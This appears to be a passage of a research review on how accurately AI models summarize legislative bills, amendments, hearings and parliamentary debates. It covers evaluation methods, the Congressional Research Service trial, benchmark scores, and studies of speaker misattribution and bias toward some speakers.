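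The most common source of ambiguity, at 38 percent, was incomplete or indirect information in the document. For instance, a document might give only part of a person's name while the statement gives the full name. Bills produce many such cases. A cited passage may read "the Secretary shall issue rules", while the summary names the Secretary of Labor because another section defines the term. Annotators need a rule for whether the citation must include the definition.

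Training helps annotators, but they still make mistakes. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that individual annotators were about 77 percent accurate after two rounds of training. When two of them agreed on a label, accuracy was 89 percent.

People also excuse some errors in a summary that is mostly right. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether human labels follow this rule, using four datasets with one label per summary. They had five model judges rate every sentence, then compared each summary's human label with its average and worst sentence ratings. The labels matched the average more closely for all five judges on two datasets, and for three of the five on the other two.

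This evidence is indirect, because a single false alarm by a judge distorts the worst rating much more than the average. But a manual check supports the conclusion. An annotator reviewed 78 sentences that all five judges had flagged in summaries labeled "faithful" and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. The researchers found a similar pattern within sentences, where people sometimes accepted a sentence that contained an unsupported claim. A reader of a generally accurate bill summary could easily accept one wrong exemption in the same way. Annotators should therefore judge each claim separately.

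### Model judges on legal claims

*GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the closest test to checking a cited bill summary. Its model judge compares each claim in a legal answer with the cited source and labels it supported, partially supported, unsupported or miscited. Two annotators with legal training labeled 148 of the claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. Their labels agreed closely with each other (kappa of 0.85), but the judge's labels agreed much less with theirs (kappa of 0.28).

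It did better at the simpler task of flagging claims with any kind of problem. It caught 88 percent of the problem claims, and 80 percent of the claims it flagged had a problem. Its F1 score, a kind of average of these two rates, was 0.84.

That score is less impressive than it looks, because flagging every claim would have produced an F1 score of 0.80. The researchers had chosen 37 claims from each of the judge's four categories, so three quarters of the sample consisted of claims that it had flagged. The published rates imply that 88 of the 131 claims on which the annotators agreed had a problem. They also imply that 11 of the 35 claims that the judge approved had a problem, which a staff member who checked only the flagged claims would have missed.

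Citation checks have a known weakness with claims about what a document lacks. In one of the judge's reports, an answer said that a contract didn't address who owned intellectual property, and cited a clause on revenue sharing. The judge marked the claim as unsupported because the clause was about something else. But no single clause could show that the whole contract omits a subject. Bill summaries need such claims too, for example to say that a bill leaves an exemption unchanged.

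The test also couldn't detect claims that the judge lost when it split up an answer, because the annotators worked from its list.

Other tests found closer agreement between judges and people:

- In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge that graded answers about statutes agreed with people 88.3 percent of the time. It rejected answers that people accepted in 10.8 percent of cases and accepted answers that people rejected in only 0.9 percent. The human raters had an official answer to compare with, which a new bill summary doesn't have.
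- In *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), which tests citations in Chinese legal research reports, the kappa between the judge and an expert was 0.82.
- In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a judge and two annotators rated 70 medical claims against exact quotations. The kappas for the three pairs of raters were between 0.81 and 0.86.

The medical result suggests that judges do well when the evidence is a short quotation. A bill summary that quotes the exact words it relies on may therefore be easier to check automatically, as long as the quotation includes any exceptions.

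A model judge that is stricter than a human annotator is sometimes right. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reports that three model judges agreed with two annotators on 80 to 95 percent of claims. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied a stricter standard for overstatement.

### What to record for a bill summary

A sound test of bill summaries would record each claim and each omission, so anyone could recalculate the scores or look up the errors behind them.

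The record should begin with the bill's number, version and date, along with the date of any existing law the annotators used. Without these, an annotator could check a correct claim against the wrong version and mark it as an error.

For each claim, annotators should record whether it is true under the bill and existing law, and separately whether the cited passages support it. The XML study of Idaho and New Jersey bills similarly scored finding a citation separately from resolving it. Annotators should also distinguish contradictions, overstatements and missing citations, because each needs a different correction. For a claim about a hearing, they would also need to identify the speaker.

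To find omissions, someone who knows the subject should list the bill's main provisions before reading the summary, so that the summary doesn't influence which provisions they consider important. The list should include exceptions, definitions that change who is covered, effective dates and penalties.

The severity of an error should depend on what a reader would get wrong. An error is serious if it changes who the bill covers, what they must do, when they must do it or how much money is involved. *LegalCiteTrust* has a label for a "minor omission" but gives it the same score as a fully consistent claim, so the total score does not reflect the difference. A test of bill summaries should report the number of serious errors separately.

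For the summary of the committee's scheduling bill without the exemption, part of the record might look like this:

| Item | True? | Do the citations support it? | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| C. Threshold falls from 50 to 35 | Yes | Yes | None |
| D. Effective date | Yes | No, the date is in section 5 | Minor |
| E. Fines pay for job training | Yes | No citation | Minor |
| Exemption for seasonal employers | Omitted | – | Serious |

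If a model judge fills in the record, people who know legislation should check a random sample of its verdicts on similar bills. The sample has to include claims that the judge approved, because nobody would otherwise look for errors among them.

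## How accurate model summaries of bills and amendments are

The two largest tests of AI bill summaries used different measures and got very different results. In a trial by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), fewer than 3 percent of the summaries met the agency's standards. In a Thomson Reuters test, recent models scored between 82 and 90 out of 100 for summarizing legal documents, including bills. Both results can be right because CRS counted whole summaries that were fit to publish, while an average score can be high even if most summaries contain an error. Neither result includes a rate of faulty citations.

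### The Congressional Research Service trial

CRS director Karen Donfried told the Committee on House Administration on June 25, 2026, that the agency had tested six models on about 1,000 bills. Staff reviewed the summaries for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. *Mix and Match*, a First Branch Forecast newsletter article about the hearing, puts the total at 3,000 summaries. At most about 90 of them (3%) passed. If every model had summarized every bill, there would have been about 6,000, so the models may have worked on different bills, some much harder than others.

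The 3 percent acceptance rate is an average over all six models. If each model wrote 500 summaries and one wrote all the acceptable ones, that model's rate could have been 18 percent. An office choosing a tool would want the best model's rate, but CRS has not made it public.

Accounts of the trial's dates differ. FedScoop reported that the testing took two years. First Branch Forecast reported that Donfried's written testimony put it in fiscal 2024, which ended that September, and that CRS used the free versions of popular products. If so, every model tested is now more than two years old, and some were probably not the best available even then. The free version of ChatGPT, for example, ran on GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, until May 2024. Current models would very likely do better, but the trial doesn't show how much better.

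The Committee on House Administration's *Flash Report* (2023) mentions that a Library of Congress lab was experimenting with generating bill summaries in October 2023. In March 2024, Robert Newlen, then interim director of CRS, told a House panel that the agency was looking at developing five models for the task. He also said that CRS had reviewed examples of the AI bill summaries Politico offered its subscribers, and that they "did not pass the test", according to FedScoop. That summer, the Committee on House Administration (2024) reported that many of the Library's AI experiments, which covered more than bill summaries, needed further work before their results were good enough to use.

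CRS has not published the prompts, the rule for passing a summary or the reasons for rejecting one. The reasons matter because only one of the four standards is about accuracy. In the invented example from earlier sections, a committee's version of a scheduling bill lowers a threshold from 50 employees to 35. Summaries of it might fail like this:

| Standard | A summary that might fail it |
|---|---|
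| Accuracy | "The bill would cover employers with 25 or more employees." |
| Coherence | The summary refers to "the exempt category" without having mentioned an exemption. |
| Relevance | Half the summary is about the bill's title and its statement of purpose. |
| Objectivity | "The bill would protect workers from unfair schedules." |

Only the first would give a reader a wrong number. Meeting four standards at once is also hard. If each summary had a 41 percent chance of meeting each standard, and the chances were independent, fewer than 3 percent of summaries would meet all four. In practice, a bad summary probably fails several standards together, but a 97 percent rejection rate still doesn't mean that 97 percent of summaries contain factual errors.

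A CRS summary also has to explain how a bill would change the law, as Donfried pointed out at the hearing. If CRS gave the models bills without the laws they amend, even a capable model would have lacked the information to write many of the summaries correctly. A fair test of current models would supply both the bill and the law it amends.

It would also include summaries written by people. CRS has not reported how reviewers would rate its analysts' first drafts without knowing who wrote them. Some of those drafts would presumably fail too. Reviewers who knew that a model had written every summary may also have been stricter than usual.

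Despite these gaps, the trial showed CRS whether it could publish what the models wrote. Staff had to read at least 33 summaries to find one they could use. The trial is less informative about whether models can help an analyst write faster, because a draft with one wrong date counts as a failure just as a draft that misunderstands the whole bill does, even though an analyst could fix the date in a minute. CRS has since turned to AI for smaller steps, such as identifying the bills headed to the floor.

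### The next comparison

According to Legis1, CRS plans to spend 12 months in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, comparing ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot. The published accounts don't specify whether the comparison will include bill summaries. It should include them, because the results could replace the 3 percent figure with one that applies to current tools.

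These products are awkward to test over a year because the company behind each one can replace the underlying model at any time. Perplexity and Copilot can also run models from other companies. A result for "Copilot" would be hard to interpret without the date of each summary and the model that wrote it. If CRS tested the products on one set of bills in the first month and another in the last, it could mistake a better model for an easier set of bills.

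CRS has separately asked for $1.6 million a year for more specialized, confidential models and five data scientists and developers. According to the Committee on House Administration, Donfried told Representative Stephanie Bice that if the Library of Congress also gets money for an AI platform, CRS could train a model on legislative data and would then be equipped to produce bill summaries. First Branch Forecast doubts that Congress will fund the new staff.

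### BillSum and the Thomson Reuters scores

BillSum is a public dataset that pairs bills with their official summaries. Its test portion contains 3,269 federal and 1,237 California bills. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues at Thomson Reuters used it to test their own Thomson models and several competitors, and had a model grade the summaries. Their main results combine scores from BillSum and other legal summarization tests into one score from 0 to 100.

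The table gives that score for twelve models. For comparison, the last column has their scores on the Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark, which tests AI agents on legal work.

| Model | Legal summarization | Legal agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson 1.0 Large | 90.0 | 85.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 90.0 | 84.6 |
| Thomson 1.0 Small | 89.4 | 73.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.4 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.1 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 89.0 | 69.5 |
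| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.3 | 86.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 87.7 | 83.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3 | 76.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.8 | 80.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.3 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 82.5 | 70.6 |

The summarization scores are high, but they hardly distinguish strong models from weak ones. Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model, scored slightly above Claude Opus 4.8 on summaries and 53 points below it on agent tasks. Perhaps summarizing a legal document is now easy enough that a small model does it as well as a large one. Or the judge may miss mistakes a stronger model would avoid, such as a dropped exception, and mostly reward clear writing and good coverage of the main points.

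The training history of the Thomson models gives some support to the second explanation. The large one started as Qwen3.5-397B, which scored 82.5. Retraining to change how it handles politically contested topics raised its score to 87.9, and the legal training that followed added only 2.1 points. The retraining could easily have changed the length or tone of the summaries, and model judges can be sensitive to both, but it is hard to see why it would make the model read law more accurately. The small Thomson model ended only 0.4 points above the Qwen model it started from.

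Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research products, chose the tests and built one of the two models tied for first place. That is a reason for caution, although the other model, GLM-5.2, came from another company, and all the models received the same prompts. The bigger limitation for legislatures is that the score combines bills with other legal documents, so a model could do worse on bills than its total suggests.

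BillSum is also easier than a legislature's daily work. Its federal bills date from 1993 to 2018, and their official summaries have been online for years, so both may be in a current model's training data, whereas a newly introduced bill has no summary yet. The dataset includes only bills of 5,000 to 20,000 characters, which excludes very long ones such as appropriations bills. Staff need the most help with those, because an exception can be hundreds of pages from the rule it modifies.

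### How a high score can go with a low pass rate

A reviewer who rejects a summary for any error will reject most summaries unless nearly every claim is right. If each of n claims is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is pⁿ. If each claim has a 79 percent chance of being right, a 15-claim summary has about a 3 percent chance of being entirely right.

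Longer summaries are less likely to be perfect:

| Share of claims that are right | 5 claims | 15 claims | 40 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 31% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 21% | 1% |
| 97% | 86% | 63% | 30% |
| 99% | 95% | 86% | 67% |

Errors in a summary are rarely independent, so this does not show that the models in the CRS trial got 79 percent of their claims right. A model that misreads the definition of "employer" may get four claims wrong in one summary and none in the next. If 90 percent of claims were accurate and every faulty summary had half its claims wrong, 80 percent of summaries would have no errors, compared with 21 percent if errors were independent.

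Errors can also be spread more evenly than they would be by chance. If each rejected summary had exactly one wrong claim out of 15, 93.5 percent of all claims would be right, but only 3 percent of summaries would pass. This is the highest accuracy that a 3 percent pass rate allows for 15-claim summaries if reviewers reject only for factual errors. CRS also rejected summaries for other reasons, so the true share of correct claims could be higher.

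So the two tests' results would be compatible even if both had used the same models and bills. The Thomson Reuters test actually used much newer models, and its judge didn't have to decide whether CRS could publish the summary under its name. A score of 90 doesn't imply that 90 percent of claims are right, because the judge may not have scored by counting claims.

A staff member sorting 200 bills by subject can tolerate a wrong detail in most summaries, as long as the subject is right. But someone reading a single summary before a vote needs to know what share of summaries contain a serious error, and neither test reports this.

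### French amendments

The French government was using a tool to summarize amendments before CRS had finished its trial. Members of the French parliament often propose thousands of amendments to one bill, and civil servants have to summarize each for the briefing notes that ministers use in debates. *LLaMandement* (Gesnouin, Tannier and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that the finance ministry adapted from Meta's LLaMA to write these summaries. The model was trained on 15,397 amendments from 2023, each paired with a summary by a civil servant.

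The task is narrower than the one CRS set. An amendment averages about two pages, the summary is normally one sentence, and the member who proposes the amendment has to attach an explanation of it. The explanation helps a great deal, but it can also mislead. In an amendment that Gesnouin and colleagues reproduce, the operative text changes €500 to €600, €200 to €300 and €800 to €1,000 in a paragraph of the tax code, without mentioning what the money is for. Only the explanation identifies it as a tax-free allowance for employees who cycle or carpool to work. The explanation also suggests that the state could pay half of the new maximum, or €500. A model could combine the two and write:

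> The state would pay €500 toward each employee's allowance.

The amendment's operative text and its explanation both contain the number 500. The explanation discusses such a payment, but the operative text doesn't provide for one. A citation to the whole amendment would still look convincing.

To evaluate the system, ten experienced tax drafters rated summaries of 30 amendments without being told who or what had written them. The ratings, converted to a 20-point scale, were as follows:

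| Author of the summaries | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Human drafters | 16.5 | 5.2 |
| LLaMA 70B, with examples in the prompt | 15.5 | 6.4 |
| LLaMandement 13B | 15.1 | 6.8 |
| LLaMandement 7B | 14.1 | 6.4 |
| LLaMA 70B, without examples | 13.9 | 5.4 |
| mT5, an older model | 4.9 | 5.7 |

Gesnouin and colleagues conclude that the larger version of their model approached human performance. The averages support this, but the standard deviations are less reassuring. On a scale with a maximum of 20, the model's average of 15.1 and standard deviation of 6.8 mean that at least about a tenth of its scores were below 10. The same calculation for the human drafters gives a minimum of about 2 percent. The real shares could be much larger. A minister who has to respond to hundreds of amendments in a night is probably more concerned about the worst summaries than the average one.

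The drafters and their colleagues had written the human summaries over the previous year, so a drafter could have recognized some of them when rating them. The test covered only 30 amendments. The drafters also gave one overall rating instead of counting factual errors, so a low rating could mean a false statement, a missing figure or clumsy legal language.

The result also bears on CRS's hope of training a model on legislative data. LLaMA 70B had no special training, but with a few sample summaries in its prompt (seven in the version Gesnouin and colleagues print), it scored slightly higher than the specially trained model. The trained model was less than a fifth the size and so cheaper to run, which was one of the ministry's aims. For quality alone, CRS might gain as much from choosing a better general model and showing it good examples. The evidence is weak because all of these models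 are obsolete and the study didn't train the 70B model, but comparing the two approaches would cost far less than a new platform.

France's tax authority used AI summaries while working on the 2024 finance bill. Simpler software, without a language model, assigned 94 percent of about 5,400 amendments to the responsible offices in under ten minutes and found that about a sixth had existing counterparts. An office could then reuse its earlier work on a similar amendment instead of generating a new summary. Reuse is probably safer when the texts are identical, but an amendment would need a new check even if only one number differed.

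Gesnouin and colleagues released the model's summaries from the bill's first reading in the Senate, so anyone could compare them with the amendments and count the errors, including those in summaries that ministers' staff might have used. No such count or later evaluation of the system appears to be public.

### A panel's view of a defense bill

Some tests collect expert opinions without counting errors. In George Mason University's *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting*, researchers had ChatGPT and Grok analyze the FoRGED Act, Senator Roger Wicker's bill to overhaul how the US Defense Department buys equipment. The models summarized the bill in plain language, compared it with past reforms and predicted legal challenges. A panel that included members of the Senate Armed Services Committee then reviewed the models' work.

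The panel found many of the summaries and comparisons helpful. It thought the models were worse at understanding the interests of the groups affected by the bill, and noted that they couldn't always explain what they didn't know. The second weakness is serious in a summary because readers have no reason to check a fluent guess. The panel recommended asking models mainly questions they are likely to have enough information to answer.

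George Mason University gives no error rate, and the test covered one bill. The panelists knew defense procurement well, so they may have found a summary helpful even if it contained mistakes, which they could correct without much thought. Many of the people who would rely on such a summary lack that knowledge. The panel's approval is therefore better evidence that models can save experts time than that newcomers can trust the summaries.

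### No error rate for citations

No public study appears to report how often citations in AI summaries of pending bills fail to support their claims, and no state legislature appears to have published a test that measures this. The tests above graded whole summaries, and a summary that CRS would accept could still cite the wrong section.

One trained person, spending ten minutes per citation, could make a first estimate of the share of faulty citations in about two working weeks. If about 5 percent of citations were faulty, checking a random sample of roughly 460 would measure the rate to within 2 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. That is about 30 summaries with 15 citations each. The sample would have to be larger if errors cluster in a few summaries, as they probably do, and a second person should check some of the same citations.

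CRS could improve the evidence on accuracy even sooner. If its staff recorded why they rejected summaries among the 3,000 they have already reviewed, the agency could publish the number of factual errors by model. The models are old, which would still limit what anyone could conclude about current tools. But legislators would at least know whether the 97 percent that failed were wrong about the bills or didn't read like CRS's work.

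## How accurate model summaries of hearings and debates are

A faithful summary of a hearing has to report who said what, even when the speaker was mistaken. No public study appears to measure how often AI summaries of US congressional hearings do this. The closest evidence comes from debates in the European Parliament and the Italian Chamber of Deputies, public hearings in Brazil, and tests on shorter texts.

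### What makes a hearing hard to summarize

Suppose a committee holds a hearing on the scheduling bill. Omar Diaz, an economist, testifies that laws requiring 14 days' notice of schedules cut staff turnover in half. Ruth Bell, a shop owner, testifies that such a law would force the shop to close on some weekends. A member asks Bell, "Why do you oppose giving workers any notice at all?" Bell replies, "I give mine a week." A summary could then contain errors that a summary of the bill could not:

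| Claim in the summary | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| "Advance notice cuts staff turnover in half." | Presents Diaz's testimony as a fact |
| "Bell said that advance notice cuts staff turnover in half." | Names the wrong witness |
| "Bell opposes giving workers any notice." | Turns the member's premise into Bell's view |
| "Diaz said that advance notice slightly reduces turnover." | Changes what the witness said |

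Each claim could have a citation to the right page of the transcript. Software that only compared words would probably accept the claim that names Bell instead of Diaz, because only the name is wrong.

Loaded questions like the one to Bell are common. Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025) give the example "Isn't it true that your agency failed to act?" in *C-QUERI*, a dataset of questions and answers from US hearings. They point out that a member who asks this is making an accusation, not seeking information. A summary is inaccurate if it reports, based on such a question alone, that the hearing established the agency's failure.

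Hearings are also long. Hiray, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *CoCoHD*, collected 32,435 transcripts of congressional hearings from 1997 to early 2024. The paper gives their average length as 33,274 words in one passage and 38,724 in another. Even at the lower average, a transcript takes more than two hours to read at 250 words a minute.

Official transcripts take months or years to appear, if they appear at all. When Hiray and colleagues collected their data, they found no transcripts from the House Energy and Commerce Committee for 2021 and 2022, because the committee had prioritized video during the pandemic. A summary based on the witnesses' written statements instead of a transcript would include Diaz's figure but not Bell's answer about a week's notice.

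### The right words under the wrong name

Before software can report who said what, it has to find where each speaker starts and stops. This is harder in congressional transcripts because they use titles, first names and capital letters inconsistently, and the accompanying data sometimes omits witnesses. Rudra and colleagues checked 5,000 stretches of speech that their software had separated and found that 302 were split wrongly, including 226 that merged separate remarks. The newest Congress in the sample had the most errors, with 69 merged stretches out of 500. A model given a merged stretch would receive one person's words under another person's name, and could misattribute them even if it summarized the text accurately.

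Models also misattribute statements when the transcript is clear. *PublicHearingBR* (Fernandes, Dobins and colleagues, 2024) had ChatGPT list the participants and their opinions for 206 hearings in Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, with transcripts averaging about 18,000 words. It compared these lists with articles by the Chamber's news agency, which reported about 11 opinions per hearing.

ChatGPT listed 44.9 percent of the opinions in the articles. Only 24.8 percent of the opinions it listed were in the articles, but journalists with limited space leave out many relevant opinions, so an opinion missing from the articles isn't necessarily a mistake. A consultant to the Chamber found a more serious problem by comparing each of the 4,238 listed opinions with the four most similar passages from the named person's own remarks. The passages didn't support 504 of the opinions, or 11.9 percent, which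 is two or three per hearing. Some of these opinions belonged to another speaker, and others were factually wrong. The true share of unsupported opinions could be lower, because support might have been elsewhere in the person's remarks.

These results are dated, and current models would probably do better, but the method of checking is still useful. If a summary says "Bell said that advance notice cuts staff turnover in half" when another speaker said it, checking the claim against only Bell's remarks would reveal the error, while checking it against the whole transcript would not.

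Automating that check was harder. With the strictest of three prompts, GPT-4o caught 91 percent of the unsupported opinions, but it also rejected 22 percent of the valid ones. Because most opinions were valid, nearly two thirds of its rejections were wrong. A more lenient prompt reduced false alarms to under 5 percent but caught only 67 percent of the unsupported ones.

A summary can also leave out the speaker's name. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), annotators examined 192 summaries that the model Llama 3.3 70B had written of conversations between a person and an AI assistant. In 20.8 percent of the summaries, at least one sentence presented something a speaker had said as a fact. The researchers consider this acceptable when little is at stake, but it isn't acceptable in a hearing summary, where "Advance notice cuts staff turnover in half" would present a disputed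 estimate as an established fact.

Those conversations had only two participants and at most 20 turns, so the percentage doesn't apply to hearings. A hearing has more speakers for a model to mix up, but they have names and titles, which might make a model more likely to attribute their statements.

### Scoring each speaker separately

The usual automatic scores for summaries hardly register a reversed position. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, show this with an invented debate about office spending. John strongly supports spending more on doughnuts, Paul thinks the proposal is a waste of money, and Ringo wants to spend the money on pastries. The researchers scored four summaries of the debate with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words, and ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of adjacent words. They then applied BERTScore to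 one speaker at a time:

| Summary | BERTScore, whole debate | ROUGE-2, whole debate | BERTScore, by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's positions reversed | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Ringo omitted | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

The accurate paraphrase ranks last on both ordinary scores, below a summary that reverses the two positions, so that John opposes the doughnuts and Paul supports them. That summary has nearly all the right words but switches who they apply to.

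To score speakers separately, Cunningham and colleagues give a second model the summary and one speaker's name, but not the debate. The model lists the issues, position, arguments and proposals that the summary attributes to that speaker, and the researchers use BERTScore to compare this reconstruction with the original speech. If the summary attributes one speaker's view to another, neither speaker's reconstruction will match their speech well. A speaker left out of the summary scores zero because there is nothing to reconstruct.

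The method depends on the second model's reading of the summary. Three experts checked its reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged them accurate and complete 96 percent of the time. The researchers also repeated the reconstruction with three other models for 147 speeches, and the scores from any two models correlated at 0.74 or higher.

Scoring by speaker puts the four doughnut summaries in a more sensible order, but the summary with reversed positions scores only 0.06 below the accurate paraphrase. BERTScore still measures similarity, and "John supports the proposal" is similar to "John opposes the proposal". The method is therefore better at detecting when a summary ignores a speaker than when it reverses a speaker's view.

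### Who gets left out

Cunningham and colleagues used this method on 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, which contained 1,242 speeches. Five models each summarized every debate in four ways from the original languages and in the same four ways from the official English translation, producing 2,000 summaries.

When a model summarized a whole debate in one step, a speaker's place in the order strongly affected how well the summary represented the speech. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did best with early speakers. Two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, did best with late ones and left out many speakers in the middle entirely. GPT-5 was the most even. The researchers fitted a curve to the scores for each model, and its published coefficients imply these values:

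| Model | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The scores are mainly useful for comparing speakers. With Claude Sonnet 4, the middle speaker's score was less than half the first speaker's. Any short summary of a long speech will score well below 1, so a score of 0.46 doesn't mean that the summary kept 46 percent of the speech.

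At a congressional hearing, the chair and the senior members speak first, so a summary with this bias would favor people who already have the most influence. It would also favor witnesses' opening statements over their later answers to questions, where a member is most likely to expose a weakness in the testimony.

Language made a smaller difference. Speakers of languages with fewer Wikipedia articles, which the researchers used as a rough measure of training data, generally had lower scores. Surprisingly, this was also true when the model worked from the official English translation. The Parliament's translations, which often go through a third language, may have lost some of the meaning. BERTScore may also work less well in these languages, which would explain part of the gap.

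The Claude models also represented left-of-center parties more fully than others. The difference was mainly in how much of a speech the summaries included, rather than how accurately they reported it. Phi-4 had a similar bias, but the researchers could measure it only after they reduced the number of speakers the model left out.

A staff member from a right-of-center party could reasonably object to a tool with this bias, even if every sentence it wrote was true. The study doesn't establish what causes the bias, though. The comparison controlled for speaking order but not for the length or style of the speeches, which may differ between parties.

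The debates are 20 years old because the Parliament stopped publishing official translations after that term. They have been public long enough that the models may have been trained on them. They also averaged only 25 speeches each and consisted of statements rather than questions and answers. A long hearing, where an answer can be a single word, might give quite different results.

### Summarizing in stages

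Cunningham and colleagues told five models to "give equal attention to all speakers", but the instruction had no significant effect on any model's bias toward early or late speakers. It also lowered GPT-5's scores overall. By the published coefficients, the middle speaker's score fell from 0.42 to 0.28.

Changing the procedure worked better. In the researchers' most elaborate version, the model first summarizes each speech on its own, under headings such as position, argument and proposal. It then combines all the positions into one summary, all the arguments into another, and does the same for issues and proposals. Finally, it writes the debate summary from those four. This gave a much flatter pattern:

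| Model | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Fairness improved partly because early speakers' scores fell. With Claude Sonnet 4, the middle speaker's score rose from 0.17 to 0.26, while the first speaker's fell from 0.46 to 0.38. That is probably a good trade-off for a hearing summary, but it is worse for a reader who mostly wants the chair's opening statement.

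The researchers credit staged summarizing as a whole, but the step that groups positions and arguments seems to account for much of the benefit. They also tested a shorter version that goes straight from the speech summaries to the debate summary. It made little difference for the Claude models. With Phi-4, it raised the last speaker's score from 0.19 to 0.55 but left the middle speaker's at 0.08, which made the bias worse. A model can also neglect the middle of a long list of speech summaries.

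Fernandes and colleagues also recommend summarizing each participant separately, for a different reason. A model that sees only Bell's remarks can't attribute one of Diaz's opinions to Bell. The researchers didn't test this approach, and it works only if the software has separated the speakers correctly.

Strict separation would cause new errors in summaries of hearings. Suppose a member asks Diaz, "Did your study include any shops with fewer than 50 employees?" and Diaz answers, "No." The answer means nothing without the question. Witnesses also say things like "I agree with Ms. Bell", which makes sense only alongside what Ms. Bell said. A tool for hearings should probably summarize each question with its answer and label who said which part. Rudra and colleagues built software that pairs questions with answers, but it was only 87 percent accurate at telling questions from answers.

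Staging also requires more calls to a model, 30 instead of one for a debate with 25 speeches. Each intermediate summary can introduce an error that the next step cannot detect. Citations therefore have to point to the transcript instead of the intermediate summary, or a reader would be checking one AI summary against another.

### Contested proposals that look settled

A summary can name every speaker correctly and still mislead by dropping most of the arguments on one side. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this. A model identifies the arguments for and against each provision under debate, first in the transcript and then in the summary. A formula turns these arguments into a score between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means the two sides balance.

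In the simplest case, every argument has a strength of 0.2. Arguments on the same side add up with diminishing effect, so two have a combined strength of 0.36 and three have 0.488. The provision's score then moves away from 0.5 by half the difference between the sides. Suppose one witness supports the 14-day notice rule and three oppose it, each with a separate argument:

0.5 − 0.5 × (0.488 − 0.2) = 0.356

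The score is below 0.5, so the rule met net opposition. A summary that kept the supporting argument and only one of the opposing ones would score 0.5, which would make the rule look evenly contested. Keeping only the supporting argument would raise the score to 0.6, and the rule would appear to have support.

The researchers used this method on Claude Sonnet's and Claude Haiku's summaries of two European Parliament debates. Depending on the summary, between 19 and 53 percent of the provisions were on the same side of 0.5 as in the debate, or balanced in both. All four summaries had BERTScores between 0.82 and 0.84, so that metric barely reflected the difference.

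One provision called on the European Commission and member states to continue the Better Regulation program. It scored 0.47 in the debate, which indicates slight opposition. It scored 0.89 in Haiku's summary, because that summary contained three arguments for the provision and only one against. It scored 0.54 in Sonnet's summary, which included more of the criticism.

The figures of 19 to 53 percent make the summaries look worse than they were, because a small change in score counts as a failure if it crosses 0.5. Sonnet's 0.54, for example, counts as a failure because 0.47 is on the other side of 0.5. Several other provisions scored about 0.50 in the debate, so even a tiny change could cross that line. A more forgiving measure, the share of provisions whose score stayed within 0.1 of the original, still ranged from zero to 52 percent.

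The method also depends on a model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to decide which arguments support or oppose which provisions. The model was right about 68 percent of the time in a test where experts agreed with one another on about 77 percent of cases. Some of its links look doubtful, such as counting a statement that isolation "is not an option" as an argument for Better Regulation. The study covers only two debates, so it shows that summaries can mislead but doesn't estimate how often they do. The direction of the error is still worrying, because readers have little reason to question an apparent consensus.

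### A section for every party

Another approach is to build balance into the tool. *Who Speaks Matters* (Tritella, Pozzi and Palmonari, 2026) describes ParliamentRAG, which answers questions about the positions of the ten parliamentary groups in Italy's Chamber of Deputies. It searches 40,416 speeches and writes a separate section for each group before combining them. If it finds nothing from a group, it has to report that instead of guessing.

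ParliamentRAG's model marks each quotation with a placeholder that gives the positions of its first and last characters in the transcript, and ordinary software then copies in that text. Because the model never writes the quoted words itself, a misquotation can occur only if the software or transcript is faulty.

The researchers compared ParliamentRAG with Google's NotebookLM on 15 topics. All of ParliamentRAG's quotations matched the transcript exactly, compared with 95 percent of NotebookLM's. On average, ParliamentRAG quoted 97 percent of the groups, and NotebookLM, which had instructions to cover every group, quoted 95 percent. Some of NotebookLM's failures to match may have been trivial changes, such as punctuation, but a legislator who reads out a quotation in a debate needs it to be exact.

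Six journalists, parliamentary staff members and policy analysts compared the answers without knowing which system had written them. The table gives their average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5:

| | ParliamentRAG | NotebookLM |
|---|---|---|
| Answer quality | 4.04 | 4.30 |
| Clarity | 4.27 | 4.51 |
| Coverage of sources | 4.64 | 4.39 |
| Relevance of sources | 4.07 | 3.84 |
| Perceived balance | 4.66 | 4.48 |
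| Overall satisfaction | 4.24 | 4.27 |

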